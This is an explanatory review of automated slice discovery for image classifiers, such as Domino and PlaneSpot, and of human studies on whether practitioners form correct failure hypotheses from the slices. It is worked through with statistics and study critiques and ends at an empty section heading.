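# Can practitioners use automatically discovered model failures? The evidence from human studies

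## What is a failure slice, and what is a person meant to do with it?

Developers usually judge a machine learning model by its average accuracy on a test set, a collection of labelled examples not used in training. This average barely changes if the model fails badly on one rare kind of image. Slice discovery methods automatically search for groups of examples where the model fails in this way. Most of these methods leave the last step to a person, who looks at the groups and describes where the model goes wrong.

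Stop signs in snow are a good example. In *Adaptive Testing of Computer Vision Models* (Gao, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022), people looked for failures in the object detector of Google Cloud Vision, a commercial image-recognition service. On a public dataset, the detector had an average precision of 0.7 to 0.8 for the tested categories, stop signs and bicycles. (Average precision runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when a detector finds more of the objects with fewer false alarms.) The testers still found that the detector missed stop signs partly hidden by snow. *Where Does My Model Underperform?* (Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues, 2023) describes a hypothetical company that has a new detector for a self-driving car and a pile of dash-cam photos, but does not yet know that snow is a problem.

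Usually nobody has tagged the photos as "snow" or "no snow", so the company can't simply compare accuracy on the two groups. *Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022) calls such unlabeled groups hidden and gives a medical example. Models that detect collapsed lungs in chest X-rays can learn to look for the chest drain, a device that doctors insert during treatment. They then make frequent errors on patients without a drain, for whom a missed diagnosis could be fatal, and the images may have no label identifying those patients.

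A slice is a subset of the data whose members share some attribute, and a failure slice (also called an "error slice" or "blindspot") is one on which the model makes more errors than usual. Researchers choose how many more errors are enough to count, and Eyuboglu and colleagues set the margin at 10 points of accuracy in their experiments. The idea applies to text as well as images. *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Wald and colleagues, 2025) studies it in toxicity classification, where a slice might be the comments about one demographic group.

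A slice discovery algorithm takes a trained model and a labelled dataset and returns a list of subsets, without needing a predefined list of groups to look for. The model should not have been trained on that dataset. *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* (Yu, Zou and colleagues, 2025) points out that a deep network often fits its training data almost perfectly, so the few mistakes it makes there reveal little.

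High error is not enough to define a useful slice, because twenty misclassified photos drawn at random have an error rate of 100% and may have nothing else in common. The algorithm is therefore also designed to find coherent slices, whose examples share one describable feature. Coherence is harder to define than error. Yu and colleagues' formal definition sets a numerical threshold for error but requires only that the slice be as coherent as possible. They argue that no proper measure of coherence exists unless somebody has labelled the slices beforehand, though they propose a measure based on how many of a slice's members are near neighbours of each other. Johnson and colleagues count how many of the displayed images fit one description.

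The person contributes that description. A hypothesis describes in words a group on which the person believes the model underperforms, such as "the model misses stop signs in snowy surroundings". This hypothesis covers every stop sign the car will ever encounter in snowy surroundings, not just the handful of photographs in the slice.

The algorithm first groups the data into slices. A person inspects a slice and writes a hypothesis. Somebody then gathers a validation sample of examples chosen to match the hypothesis and measures the model's accuracy on them. If the hypothesis holds up, the company acts on it. According to Johnson and colleagues, earlier papers mostly stopped at finding a description that fitted the slice.

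### How Domino and PlaneSpot find slices

Johnson and colleagues tested two algorithms, Domino and PlaneSpot, in a controlled user study. Both cluster images that resemble each other and on which the model behaves similarly. They differ mainly in how they define resemblance.

Domino first turns each image into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for similar images. For ordinary photographs, it uses CLIP, a separate model trained on 400 million image-text pairs. CLIP also embeds text in the same space, so a photo of a snowy street should lie close to the words "a snowy street".

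Next comes the clustering. Domino fits a Gaussian mixture model, which treats the data as a set of overlapping clouds, each with its own centre and spread. An ordinary mixture model would group the images by appearance alone. Eyuboglu and colleagues give each cloud two further properties, the mix of true labels inside it and the mix of predictions that the tested model makes there. The fitting procedure maximises

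$$\sum_i \log \sum_j P(S_j)\,P(z_i \mid S_j)\,P(y_i \mid S_j)^{\gamma}\,P(\hat{y}_i \mid S_j)^{\gamma}$$

where $z_i$ is the embedding of image $i$, $y_i$ its true label, $\hat{y}_i$ the model's prediction and $S_j$ membership of cluster $j$. The exponent $\gamma$ sets how much labels and predictions count against appearance. A large $\gamma$ favours clusters full of one type of error, perhaps at the cost of coherence, and a small one favours clusters that look alike but may contain few errors. In the experiments $\gamma$ was 10.

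Many of the resulting clusters contain mostly correct predictions, so Domino fits 25 clusters and keeps those where predictions and labels disagree most. It scores each cluster by adding up, over all classes, the absolute difference between the class's share of predictions and its share of labels. Suppose every image in a cluster shows a stop sign and the model finds the sign in 30% of them. The shares for "stop sign" differ by 0.7, and so do the shares for "no stop sign", so the score is 1.4. If the model found 95% of the signs, the score would be 0.1 and the cluster would rank lower.

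Finally, Domino chooses a phrase to describe the slice. It averages the embeddings in the slice and subtracts the average embedding of the slice's most common class. Ideally, the difference represents what sets the slice apart, such as the snow in a slice of snowy stop signs. Domino then picks, from a list of candidate phrases, the one whose embedding has the largest dot product with this difference. For ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, the list consisted of "a photo of" followed by each of the 10,000 most frequent words on English Wikipedia.

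*Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models* (Plumb, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) introduced PlaneSpot, which judges how alike images are from the tested model's own activations instead of using an outside model. For all images of one class, it takes the numbers in the last layer before the output and reduces them to two coordinates per image with a dimension-reduction tool called scvis. It adds a third number, the model's confidence in the correct class multiplied by a weight, and fits an ordinary Gaussian mixture to the three to group the images into clusters. It ranks the clusters by error rate times number of errors, so a large cluster can rank above a smaller one with a higher error rate. For example, a cluster of 40 images with 20 errors scores 0.5 × 20 = 10, while a cluster of 12 images with 10 errors scores about 8.3.

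Domino works for someone who can only query a model, while PlaneSpot needs access to the network's internals. It is unclear which method finds better slices. On photographs in which Plumb and colleagues had planted errors, PlaneSpot recovered 48% of the planted groups and Domino 38%. Yu and colleagues ran both on the benchmark that came out of the Domino project. For rare groups, 52.5% of the top ten images in Domino's slice belonged to the right group, against 18.1% for PlaneSpot. Each method did better on its own developers' test, so the ranking deserves little weight. Both tests compared slices with groups the researchers had defined in advance, and neither required anyone to describe a slice.

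*An Introduction to Slice Discovery with Domino*, by Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, shows what the user sees when a standard image classifier has to pick out cars. The classifier makes 155 errors on a validation set of 50,000 images, and scrolling through those errors shows no obvious pattern. Domino returns a slice of 15 images with the five best-scoring phrases, and the user can plot the model's output probabilities inside and outside the slice. The plot shows that the slice contains mostly missed cars and cars recognised with low confidence. The phrases suggest that the photos were taken from inside a car, which the user can check by scrolling through the images. Other slices contain racecars, police vehicles and vintage trucks, and one has no common feature that anybody could name. Eyuboglu and colleagues also acknowledge that Domino misses over 60% of the coherent slices in their benchmark.

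PlaneSpot returns an ordered list of image groups, with no phrases to describe them. Participants in the study by Johnson and colleagues saw no phrases from Domino either. They got 20 images per slice, with the errors outlined in red, and had to describe the slice themselves.

The user also has to choose the settings. The car example uses 60 clusters and a weight of 40, while the original experiments used 25 and 10. Eyuboglu and colleagues advise users to lower the weight when slices look incoherent and to raise it when the model is not underperforming on them. This advice is sensible, but it means the user's judgment of coherence can shape the slices before anyone has formed a hypothesis.

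Even when a machine describes a slice in words, a person may still be needed, because the description can fit the images and still miss the cause of the errors. *CB-SLICE* (Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) treats finding a coherent slice and explaining it as separate challenges, and objects that a phrase from an outside model such as CLIP has no connection to how the tested model reached its decision. Its own method avoids the outside model, but works only on networks built to predict named concepts first and then the class. Another approach, which *FailureAtlas* (2025) calls tag-then-slice, is to tag the images with attributes beforehand and group them by attribute. Every slice then has a name, but a feature without a tag cannot appear as a slice.

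With all these methods, the person inspects finished slices drawn from a fixed dataset. In adaptive testing, the approach behind the Cloud Vision finding, the person instead starts by naming a topic, which is a group of related tests such as "stop signs in snow". The tool fetches images for that topic, and the person marks the model's result on each one as a pass or a failure. The tool then steers the next batch towards the failures.

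### The performance gap

To decide whether a hypothesis is correct, Johnson and colleagues compare two accuracies. Let $D$ be all the images in the dataset that show a given object, and $\Phi$ the images in $D$ that match the person's description. The performance gap of model $f$ on that group is

$$\mathrm{Gap}(f, \Phi) = \mathrm{accuracy}(f, D) - \mathrm{accuracy}(f, \Phi)$$

and the hypothesis is correct if the gap exceeds a threshold $\tau$. Since every image in $D$ contains the object, the only possible error is failing to detect it.

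Suppose the detector finds 70% of all stop signs but only 33% of those in snow. The gap is 70 − 33 = 37 percentage points. If the threshold is 20 points, the hypothesis "the model underperforms on stop signs in snow" counts as correct. If the detector had found 55% of the snowy signs, the gap would be 15 points and the hypothesis would count as incorrect, though it would be correct at a threshold of 10. An "incorrect" hypothesis can therefore describe a real weakness that is smaller than the threshold. The formula doesn't determine how large a weakness must be to matter, and a carmaker might reasonably choose a lower threshold than the developer of a photo-sorting app.

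The group is compared with the whole class, which includes the group itself, so the gap shrinks when the group is large. If the group makes up a share $p$ of the class, the gap equals $(1-p)$ times the difference between the group and everything else. Johnson and colleagues gave their participants the example of a model with 41.2% accuracy on tennis rackets without people and 86.6% on those with people, a difference of 45.4 points. If half of the racket photos had no people in them, the gap would be only 22.7 points, barely over the threshold. For a rare group such as snowy stop signs, the gap nearly equals the difference between the group and everything else.

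$\Phi$ also differs from the slice because it contains every image that fits the words, including those the model got right and the algorithm left out. Accuracy on the slice cannot replace accuracy on $\Phi$, because the algorithm picked the slice's images partly for their errors. Normally nobody has all of $\Phi$, so researchers estimate the gap from a validation sample.

### Why the wording matters

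Some repairs don't require a description of the slice. Plumb and colleagues mention that a slice can go straight into an algorithm that retrains the model to do better on those images. Most other responses do require one. For example, a company needs to know that "cluster 7" shows snowy scenes before it can send a test car to a snowy region to collect more images, or hold back the launch in places with heavy snow. The description also lets the company explain either decision to a manager or a regulator who has never seen the slice.

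Small differences in wording then lead to different actions. "Stop signs in snowy surroundings" and "stop signs partly covered by snow" could describe the same twenty photographs. If the surroundings confuse the detector, more winter footage of clean signs should help. If the detector fails because part of the sign is hidden, that footage may do little, and the detector may fail just as often in July when a branch hangs in front of the sign. To prevent vaguer descriptions, Johnson and colleagues told participants not to join two groups with "or". They also rejected "small tennis rackets", because two readers would disagree about what is small, and suggested "tennis rackets designed for children" instead.

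A false description is worse than a vague one, because people can act on it with confidence. If the detector actually works well in snow, the company spends its field-testing budget on the wrong weather and delays a launch needlessly, while the real failure remains in the product. The repair may also do damage. Johnson and colleagues cite earlier work in which fixing one weakness made a model worse on other groups.

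## What do practitioners say when their conclusions are not checked?

In many papers on slice discovery, the researchers describe the slices their own method found. *HiBug2* (Chen, Zhao and Xu, 2025) reports that early methods left the descriptions to human experts or a captioning model. Spotlight (d'Eon et al., 2022) searches a model's embedding space for areas with many failures and leaves a person to name them. Domino suggests phrases, but someone still has to check them against the images, as with the photos taken from inside a car.

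Scrolling through that slice confirms that the description fits its 15 images, but not that the classifier also misses cars in other photos of this kind. The researchers also know how their method works and want it to succeed, so their interpretation of a slice is a poor guide to a developer's.

A description can also be paired with a number that belongs to something else. *Understanding Failures of Deep Networks via Robust Feature Extraction* (Singla et al., 2021) introduced Barlow, which explains an image network's errors using its internal features, the numbers the network computes for every image. Barlow takes a group of images, such as all those the model labels "Rhodesian Ridgeback", and fits a decision tree that splits the group by feature values so that errors are concentrated in some branches. To interpret a feature, the user looks at the images on which it is highest, heatmaps marking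 the relevant regions, and images altered to raise the feature further.

The model was wrong on 20.9% of its ridgeback predictions. On images where one feature had a low value, it was wrong 31.8% of the time, and these images accounted for 45.6% of the errors. From these figures, they made up about 30% of the images predicted to be ridgebacks, and the error rate on the rest was about 16%. Singla and colleagues interpreted the feature as a dog collar. They concluded that a ridgeback prediction is more likely to be wrong if the image contains no collar, and gave the increase as 10.9 percentage points.

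However, this increase comes from comparing images with a low feature value to the whole group, and nobody had sorted the images by whether the dog wore a collar. Singla and colleagues looked at some randomly selected failures and saw no collars, but this is weak evidence without knowing how many correctly classified images also lack one. If the feature also responds to leashes, the real effect of a missing collar could be much smaller than 10.9 points.

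### The Barlow study at Microsoft

Singla and colleagues also asked other people to describe Barlow's features. In a first study, 312 crowd workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk gave 5,971 answers about 1,200 features, usually with five workers per feature. For more than 800 features, the average ratings were above 3 both for how easy the feature was to understand and for how confident workers were in their description. Singla and colleagues suggest that engineers would do even better, since crowd workers don't routinely debug models. Engineers may understand the pictures better, but they could still be confident in a wrong description, and experience can also make a wrong explanation come to mind faster.

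For the second study, the researchers recruited 14 machine learning practitioners at Microsoft through four mailing lists. All had applied machine learning to vision tasks. Each one-hour session began with an explanation of Barlow's workflow and terms. Participants then had to imagine that their team was going to deploy an image classifier and wanted to know where it went wrong and what to do about it. The classifier was a robust ResNet-50, a standard network trained to withstand small deliberate changes to its input. It sorted photographs into the 1,000 classes of ImageNet.

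Each participant inspected two groups of images. The first came from a set of five that Singla and colleagues had picked because crowd workers found the most important features easy to describe. The second was random. For each group, participants saw a decision tree with two levels of splits. At each node they could see the error rate, the share of the group's errors that fell there, the images, and a visualisation of the feature that determined the split.

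All 14 participants could describe the images that a feature picked out for at least one group, and 10 could do so for both. The first result is unsurprising, since everyone received one group with easy features. The other four participants got stuck because some features seemed to combine several concepts, such as sky and wires, or because they couldn't tell how an image's appearance related to the feature's value, or for both reasons. They wanted to see more than five examples before settling on a hypothesis.

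Next, participants said whether each feature was necessary for the task or a spurious correlation, meaning something that happens to accompany the object without being part of it. One participant concluded that a feature for seat belts "looks like a hair detector". Another thought the model only did well on water jugs photographed professionally or against a clean background. Both may be right. Checking the claim about jugs would require comparing the model's accuracy on jug photos with clean and cluttered backgrounds, which the study did not do.

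Finally, participants named the actions they would take. Data collection came up 15 times and changes to the model's architecture 12 times. Correcting labels and warning end users about the high error rate came up 9 times each. Not deploying the model came up 6 times, and 6 other answers fit none of these categories. As there were only 14 participants, at least one must have named data collection for both of their groups.

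These numbers show that Barlow's output gave people ideas, but they are little evidence of whether the ideas were good. Nobody had to pay for the new photos or explain a cancelled launch to a manager. One participant was more careful and wanted to check whether most training photos of tiger cats had green backgrounds before adding more varied ones. Checking first is right, but the one-hour session left no time for it.

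The study ended with a survey that participants filled in privately. On a seven-point scale from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree", they rated six statements:

| Statement | Strongly agree | Agree | Slightly agree | Neutral | Slightly disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The method could provide valuable insights about failures | 7 | 6 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| I would use it in the future | 7 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
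| I learned something new | 10 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The explanations were surprising | 2 | 5 | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| The features were easy to understand | 2 | 7 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| The method was easy to use | 3 | 6 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

Participants gave their highest score to "I learned something new", but someone who wrongly concluded that the model needs hair to recognise a seat belt would also agree with this statement. The lower scores for understanding the features are more informative, because participants can judge well whether they found something hard to understand. These scores are also consistent with the fact that four people couldn't describe one of their groups.

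### Newer tools, similar evaluations

Researchers still evaluate tools this way. HiBug2 uses GPT to tag every image with attributes such as "object color: white" and then searches for error slices, which are combinations of tags on which the model does badly. Chen and colleagues compared it with HiBug, an earlier tool that two of them had helped develop. They gave four machine learning and computer vision practitioners both tools and a ResNet-18 classifier that recognised bear species with 71.2% accuracy. After using the tools to find error slices, all four participants preferred HiBug2 on each of four criteria.

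A unanimous vote of four people is a small result, and a forced choice doesn't show how large the difference was. The criteria are a bigger problem. Participants could judge the first, coherence, by looking at whether the images in a slice were consistent and matched their tags. They could judge coverage, which is whether the attributes describe most of the failure scenarios in the dataset, only if they already knew those scenarios. The third criterion, listed as "utility" in the results, includes whether the attributes and tags match the failures participants expected. A tool could therefore score well by confirming what people already believed, and score worse for a true finding that nobody expected. Utility also includes whether adding images from the slice could improve the model. Chen and colleagues did retrain models on such images, but in a separate experiment without participants.

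Some of the slices may also have been flukes. In the main experiments, a combination of tags counted as an error slice if it covered at least 10 images and the model's accuracy on them was more than 20 points below its overall accuracy. HiBug2 found 1,086 such slices for ResNet-18 on just five kinds of bear. A model with 71.2% accuracy will get five or fewer right in about 13% of random groups of ten images, which is low enough for those groups to count as error slices. Larger slices are much less likely to qualify by chance, and Chen and colleagues note that results for larger slices generalise better. But a participant who sees ten white teddy bears, half of them misclassified, cannot tell from the images whether white teddy bears are a real weakness.

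*VISLIX* (Yan, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) reports a more detailed study with six industry experts, who had worked on driver assistance or autonomous driving and had an average of 6.7 years of experience. The VISLIX tool groups the errors of an object detector, and language models write an explanation of each group, including a supposed cause. None of the experts had seen the tool before or was a co-author. Three of them used it to explore detectors for cars and people, and rated the written explanations for dogs and chairs on a five-point scale. The other three did the reverse. Everyone got a ten-minute tutorial, thought aloud while using the tool for thirty minutes and then filled in a questionnaire.

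The experts praised the tool, and one said that it had inspired them to look for further reasons behind the failures and made hypotheses easy to test. In one such test, an expert noticed snow in some images, searched for "Car in the snow weather", and adjusted a similarity slider until the results contained 5 false alarms and 8 missed cars. For this group, VISLIX showed a precision of 0.38 (the share of detections that were correct) and a recall of 0.27 (the share of real cars that the detector found). The detector's counts over the whole validation set work out to a precision of about 0.80 and a recall of about 0.78. The expert concluded that snow or branches covering a car, together with low visibility, can harm the detector's performance.

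The search behind this comparison covers only errors, because VISLIX writes explanations only for errors. The tool then adds correct detections that closely resemble an error already in the group, and the reported precision and recall imply that it added just three here. A snowy photo in which the detector easily found every car could be left out because it didn't look enough like a failure. The group's results would probably have looked bad even if snow made no difference. The expert may still be right about snow, but this search was a poor way to test that.

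The same difficulty affects the chair detector. All three experts who examined it agreed that people sitting on chairs caused most of the failures, and one called this "an obvious thing". However, the image panels show only false alarms and missed objects, and leave out the chairs that were correctly detected. People sit on chairs in many photographs, and if they are just as common among the successes, the experts' explanation is wrong.

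### What ratings are good for

Asking practitioners what they think is still useful. If they can't describe a slice, they usually can't act on it, and no further test is needed to show that the output didn't help them. The four Microsoft participants who got stuck are therefore good evidence of a problem with Barlow's features. The ten who described both groups are much weaker evidence of success, because a false description would also have counted as success.

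Ratings and comments also lead to better tools. The Barlow participants wanted more than five examples per feature. Crowd workers named heatmaps alone as the most useful view in 43% of answers, and the altered images alone in 18%. The experts in Yan and colleagues' study wanted to zoom and pan, and to see the correct labels separately from the detector's predictions. Two of the six experts also complained that the explanations could be superficial and miss the specific reasons for a failure.

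Low ratings can even help researchers find false explanations. Yan and colleagues re-examined the explanations with poor average scores or strong disagreement among the experts. According to one explanation, the dog detector mistook towels, pillows and furniture for parts of a dog. After looking at the images, they thought it more likely that towels and pillows hid part of the dog or that the detector had found only part of it. The explanations for the individual images were mostly sound, but the language model seems to have combined them wrongly in its summary. In another case, the model attributed errors to fabrics and wigs when the errors actually involved very small detections. However, this procedure would miss a false explanation that convinced all the experts.

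There is also a practical argument for relying on ratings. Chen and colleagues say that error slices have no ground truth, since different people may define and label the attributes of the same images very differently. They add that fair comparisons are hard to set up because the tools' workflows vary so much. Learning how practitioners work is also useful, since little is known about how they search for failures in vision models, as Balayn, Yang and colleagues (2023) point out in *Faulty or Ready?*

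Chen and colleagues are right that a slice may have no single correct name. But once a participant has settled on a description, such as "seat belts without visible hair", a validation sample can show whether the model does worse on that group. If two people describe the same slice differently, each description can be tested this way.

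## Do discovered slices lead people to correct hypotheses?

Johnson and colleagues tested descriptions this way in a November 2023 study, which was, to their knowledge, the first to check whether slice discovery tools help people form correct hypotheses. Fifteen computer science students looked at groups of photographs and wrote 180 descriptions of where a model seemed to fail. The groups were slices from Domino, slices from PlaneSpot, or random errors. The students formed correct hypotheses more often from the algorithms' slices than from random errors, but about four in ten of the hypotheses from the algorithms' slices were still wrong.

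### The model and the slices

The photographs came from COCO, a large public dataset of everyday scenes with 91 types of object. Johnson and colleagues fine-tuned a ResNet-18, pretrained on ImageNet, on 15% of the photographs. They used another 10% to choose the best version of the model and kept the remaining 75% for slice discovery. Developers normally use most of their data for training, but a large test set gives the algorithms more examples of each rare group. However, a model trained on so few photographs probably makes more errors than a finished product would, which may make its failures easier to find.

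Johnson and colleagues call the model an object detector in the paper, but it only predicts which objects appear in a photo. They called it an image classification model in a workshop version of the study.

The study covered five objects, which the researchers picked at random from those the model recognised at least half the time. The model found the object in 83% of giraffe photos, 76% of airplane photos, 74% of ski photos, 73% of train photos and 58% of broccoli photos. The researchers ran Domino and PlaneSpot separately on the photos of each object, using default settings, and kept the top four slices from each run, which gave them 20 slices per algorithm.

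For the baseline, Johnson and colleagues made another 20 "slices" by drawing at random from the photos in which the model had missed the object. This baseline represents a developer scrolling through unsorted errors. They call the comparison a sanity check, and it is a minimal test, since an algorithm that couldn't beat random selection would be of little use.

The students had to find weaknesses that had arisen in the COCO model without anyone planting them, so the researchers had to check each hypothesis separately. The same four researchers had planted errors in models for their earlier paper on PlaneSpot. For one set of experiments, Plumb and colleagues generated simple images of squares, circles and other shapes and mislabelled all the training images in certain groups. The resulting models were right on about 99% of images outside those groups and on almost none inside them. Researchers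 who plant errors know the right answers in advance, but ordinary models rarely fail so cleanly.

### What a participant did

The researchers recruited the students through university mailing lists. All had taken a graduate-level course or had practical work experience in machine learning or a related field. They took part online, in their own time, for a $20 gift card. The study took them 30 to 55 minutes and included 12 slices, so they spent at most about four and a half minutes per slice on average.

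Each student saw four slices from each of the three sources, with a different object for each source. For example, Johnson and colleagues report that Participant 1 got random errors for airplanes, PlaneSpot slices for trains and Domino slices for giraffes. Other students got other combinations, in random order, and three students saw each slice. Each source was therefore tested equally often on every object, so Domino couldn't do better just because it had easier objects.

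Participant 1 started with a walkthrough that used tennis rackets as an example. It explained why developers look for weak groups and warned that some slices might be noisy or incoherent. But participants also read that "each slice was designed to correspond to a true model blindspot", which was false for the random errors. Students therefore had some reason to look for a real weakness in every slice, including those where nobody had tried to find one.

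Before seeing the train slices, Participant 1 saw an overview of the train photos in the dataset. It showed the number of photos, the model's accuracy on them, and a random sample of 40, with a red border around each photo where the model had missed the train. Participants could look at the sample for up to two minutes. This gave them a rough idea of what ordinary train photos look like, which a developer would already have for their own data.

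Then came the first slice, a grid of 20 photos, again with red borders around the errors. Above the grid were two numbers, the model's accuracy on these 20 photos and its accuracy on all train photos. For Domino and PlaneSpot, the photos most typical of the slice came first. The participant then answered five questions:

1. What does the slice show?
2. Which of the 20 images match this description?
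3. How difficult was it to describe the slice, from 1 (very easy) to 5 (very difficult)?
4. What is the model's accuracy on images of this type?
5. How confident are you in this estimate?

Once participants had submitted their answers, they couldn't go back and change them.

The description had to capture a single concept and match as many of the 20 images as possible, preferably at least five. If 15 images showed tennis rackets with dogs and five showed rackets with people, the right answer was "tennis rackets with dogs". One student described a group of giraffe photos as "a photo of people feeding a giraffe".

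Johnson and colleagues added the rule about a single concept after a pilot study in which people could describe freely where they thought the model underperformed. Participants often joined two groups, as in "silhouetted giraffe OR giraffe with striped animal". Earlier papers had assumed that each slice corresponds to one group, so the researchers changed the instructions to ask for only one.

This makes the answers easier to check but removes information. Suppose 12 images in a slice show giraffes next to zebras and eight show silhouettes, and only the silhouettes are a real weakness. A participant who follows the instructions writes down the zebras and gets it wrong, whereas someone in the pilot could have named both. A developer using these tools doesn't have to follow this rule and can test each group separately.

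Participants also had to describe every slice, even if they saw no pattern in it. They were told to write the description that fit the most images, which isn't quite the same as saying where the model fails. Someone who wrote "airplanes in the sky" for a mixed set of airplane photos may have followed the instructions without believing that the model has trouble with the sky. A developer who saw no pattern would probably move on to the next slice. Some of the wrong hypotheses may therefore be forced answers that nobody would have acted on. This probably affected the random errors most, because they were the hardest to describe.

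Participants knew that an algorithm had produced each slice, but not which algorithm. They could have noticed a difference, though, because a baseline slice contained only errors, with 20 red borders and an accuracy of 0%, while the other slices could include photos the model got right. This probably didn't hurt the baseline much, because nobody had told participants what an all-error slice meant, and such a slice looks, if anything, like a more serious failure.

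The reported results cover only the first three questions. Answers to the other two could have shown how far the slices misled people. If the model found 80% of the giraffes in photos of people feeding them, a slice that led students to expect 10% would have done more harm than one that led them to guess 70% with low confidence.

### How many hypotheses were correct

The researchers counted a hypothesis as correct if its performance gap was above 20 points. To estimate the gap, they searched the test set for photos that fitted each description, and they left out any hypothesis for which they found fewer than 15. They could test 136 of the 180 hypotheses, and 70 of those, or 51%, were correct. The results for each source were as follows:

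| Source of the slice | Hypotheses written | Tested | Correct | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random errors | 60 | 51 | 18 | 35% |
| PlaneSpot | 60 | 41 | 20 | 49% |
| Domino | 60 | 44 | 32 | 73% |

For the two algorithms together, 52 of 85 hypotheses were correct and 33 (39%) were wrong. The numbers of correct hypotheses were calculated from the published percentages. The appendix lists 43 tested hypotheses for Domino instead of 44, which barely changes the result.

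People who saw Domino's slices formed correct hypotheses about twice as often as people who saw random errors. The p-value, which is the probability of getting a difference at least this large by chance if the two sources were equally good, was below 0.001. PlaneSpot also beat random errors by 14 points, but this could easily be luck (p = 0.38). Domino beat PlaneSpot by 24 points, with a p-value of 0.07, slightly above the usual cutoff of 0.05.

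Johnson and colleagues repeated the comparison with other thresholds. These are the p-values they found:

| Threshold (points) | Domino vs random errors | PlaneSpot vs random errors | Domino vs PlaneSpot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.006 | 0.11 | 0.54 |
| 15 | 0.001 | 0.10 | 0.28 |
| 20 | 0.001 | 0.38 | 0.07 |
| 25 | 0.003 | 0.58 | 0.07 |
| 30 | 0.001 | 0.04 | 0.42 |
| 35 | 0.003 | 0.13 | 0.40 |
| 40 | 0.025 | 0.12 | 0.82 |

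Domino beat random errors at all seven thresholds in the table, but these results aren't independent because each row uses the same hypotheses. PlaneSpot beat random errors significantly only at 30 points. That result deserves little weight because it was one of seven tests and its p-value was just under the cutoff.

The three sources ranked in the same order at every threshold up to 50 points. The order also stayed the same when the researchers estimated the gap in two other ways, although the overall share of correct hypotheses changed a lot.

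Domino came first in the new study, in which people described the slices. This is somewhat reassuring because PlaneSpot is the researchers' own method and had beaten Domino on their earlier test with planted errors. The difference between the two algorithms may still be due to chance, but a benchmark that doesn't involve people may be a poor guide to which algorithm helps them more.

The 44 untested hypotheses could also matter. Nineteen came from PlaneSpot and 16 from Domino, but only nine from random errors. The researchers couldn't find enough matching photos to test any of the 44, either because the group is rare or because the search missed some of its members. Leaving out rare groups is unfortunate because they are a main reason to use slice discovery.

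In the worst case for Domino, all its untested hypotheses would be wrong and all the untested ones from random errors would be correct. Domino would then have 32 correct out of 60 (53%), still slightly ahead of random errors with 27 (45%). Under the same assumptions, PlaneSpot would have 20 out of 60 (33%) and fall behind random errors.

### Why random errors also worked sometimes

If a model has a large weakness, the weak group will be overrepresented among its errors, and an attentive person can notice this. That may explain why people were right 35% of the time when they looked at photos that no algorithm had sorted.

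Suppose that a fifth of all train photos were taken at night, and that the model misses 60% of the night trains and 20% of the others. It then misses 28% of all trains, close to the real figure of 27%. Night photos account for 12 of those 28 points, so a random sample of 20 errors contains eight or nine of them on average, compared with about eight of the 40 ordinary train photos in the overview. A participant who compares the two sets could correctly conclude that the model has trouble at night. The miss rate for night trains would be 32 points higher than for all trains, a gap well above the threshold.

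The same procedure can also lead people to a wrong hypothesis. If half of all train photos show a station, about 10 of 20 random errors will show one even if stations make no difference. "Trains at a station" would match more images than "trains at night", so anyone following the instructions would favour it.

This approach works best for large weaknesses in fairly common groups. If only one train photo in 100 was taken in fog, a random sample of 20 errors will usually contain at most one foggy photo, even if the model misses every train in fog. An algorithm that groups the foggy photos together has a much bigger advantage here, but the study might not have been able to test the resulting hypothesis because the dataset had so few matching photos.

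### Matching images and difficulty

Participants also found the algorithms' slices more uniform. On average, their descriptions matched 12.9 of the 20 images in a Domino slice and 12.8 in a PlaneSpot slice, compared with 8.8 for the baseline of random errors. Both algorithms scored clearly higher than the baseline (p < 0.0001), with no detectable difference between them.

The results varied a lot around these averages. For 30% of the hypotheses from Domino and PlaneSpot slices, the participant's best description matched fewer than ten of the 20 images the algorithm had grouped together.

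Participants also rated the algorithms' slices as easier to describe than the baseline slices (p < 0.0001 for each algorithm). Based on the published test statistics, if you pick one rating of a Domino slice and one of a baseline slice at random, the Domino slice is rated easier about 78% of the time, counting ties as half. For PlaneSpot, the figure is 74%. The ratings for Domino and PlaneSpot did not differ significantly from each other.

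The correctness results are less favourable to PlaneSpot. Half of its tested hypotheses were wrong, even though its slices were about as easy to describe as Domino's and the descriptions fitted about as many images. Earlier studies did not test correctness. If Johnson and colleagues hadn't either, they would have concluded that both algorithms help and that it doesn't matter which one you use. Within the algorithms' slices, the number of matching images was also almost unrelated to whether a hypothesis was correct, so developers can't avoid wrong hypotheses by acting only on slices that look uniform.

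When asked what other information would have helped, several participants wanted to see how the model did on more than 20 images. One wanted to retrieve other images from the dataset to "see how good my label (hypothesis) was". The study didn't allow this, so it measured people's first guesses. Developers who can search their own data might drop some wrong guesses before acting on them.

### What this means for someone using the tools

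The practical value of these results depends on whether developers check the hypotheses. To find one correct hypothesis, they would have to test an average of about 2.8 from random errors, 2.1 from PlaneSpot or 1.4 from Domino. If testing a hypothesis means labelling a few dozen photos, Domino halves the work compared with looking through random errors, and wrong hypotheses do little harm.

A team that skips the check is worse off. With Domino, the best of the three tools, more than a quarter of its hypotheses would still be wrong, and with PlaneSpot about half would be. Johnson and colleagues warn that using the tools as earlier papers proposed can lead users to false beliefs.

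*What Is Wrong with My Model?* (2024) repeats this warning, citing the study for the claim that models which underperform on a discovered slice often don't underperform on the complete group. This is a bit stronger than what the study found, because a hypothesis counted as wrong even if the model was 15 points worse on the group. But the paper draws a sensible conclusion, treating slice discovery as a way to come up with hypotheses that still need to be checked. It presents a separate tool for this, SemSlicer, which tries to find all the examples that fit a given description so that developers can check whether the hypothesis is true.

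## How do studies decide whether a hypothesis is correct?

The labels in COCO record that a photo contains a giraffe, but not whether anybody is feeding it. So when a student wrote "a photo of people feeding a giraffe", Johnson and colleagues had no list of matching photos to test the model on. Finding them all by hand would have required a pass through all the photos of an object for each of the 180 hypotheses, so they measured the model's accuracy on a sample of matching photos instead. How they chose the sample had a large effect on how many hypotheses counted as correct.

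### Searching for people feeding giraffes

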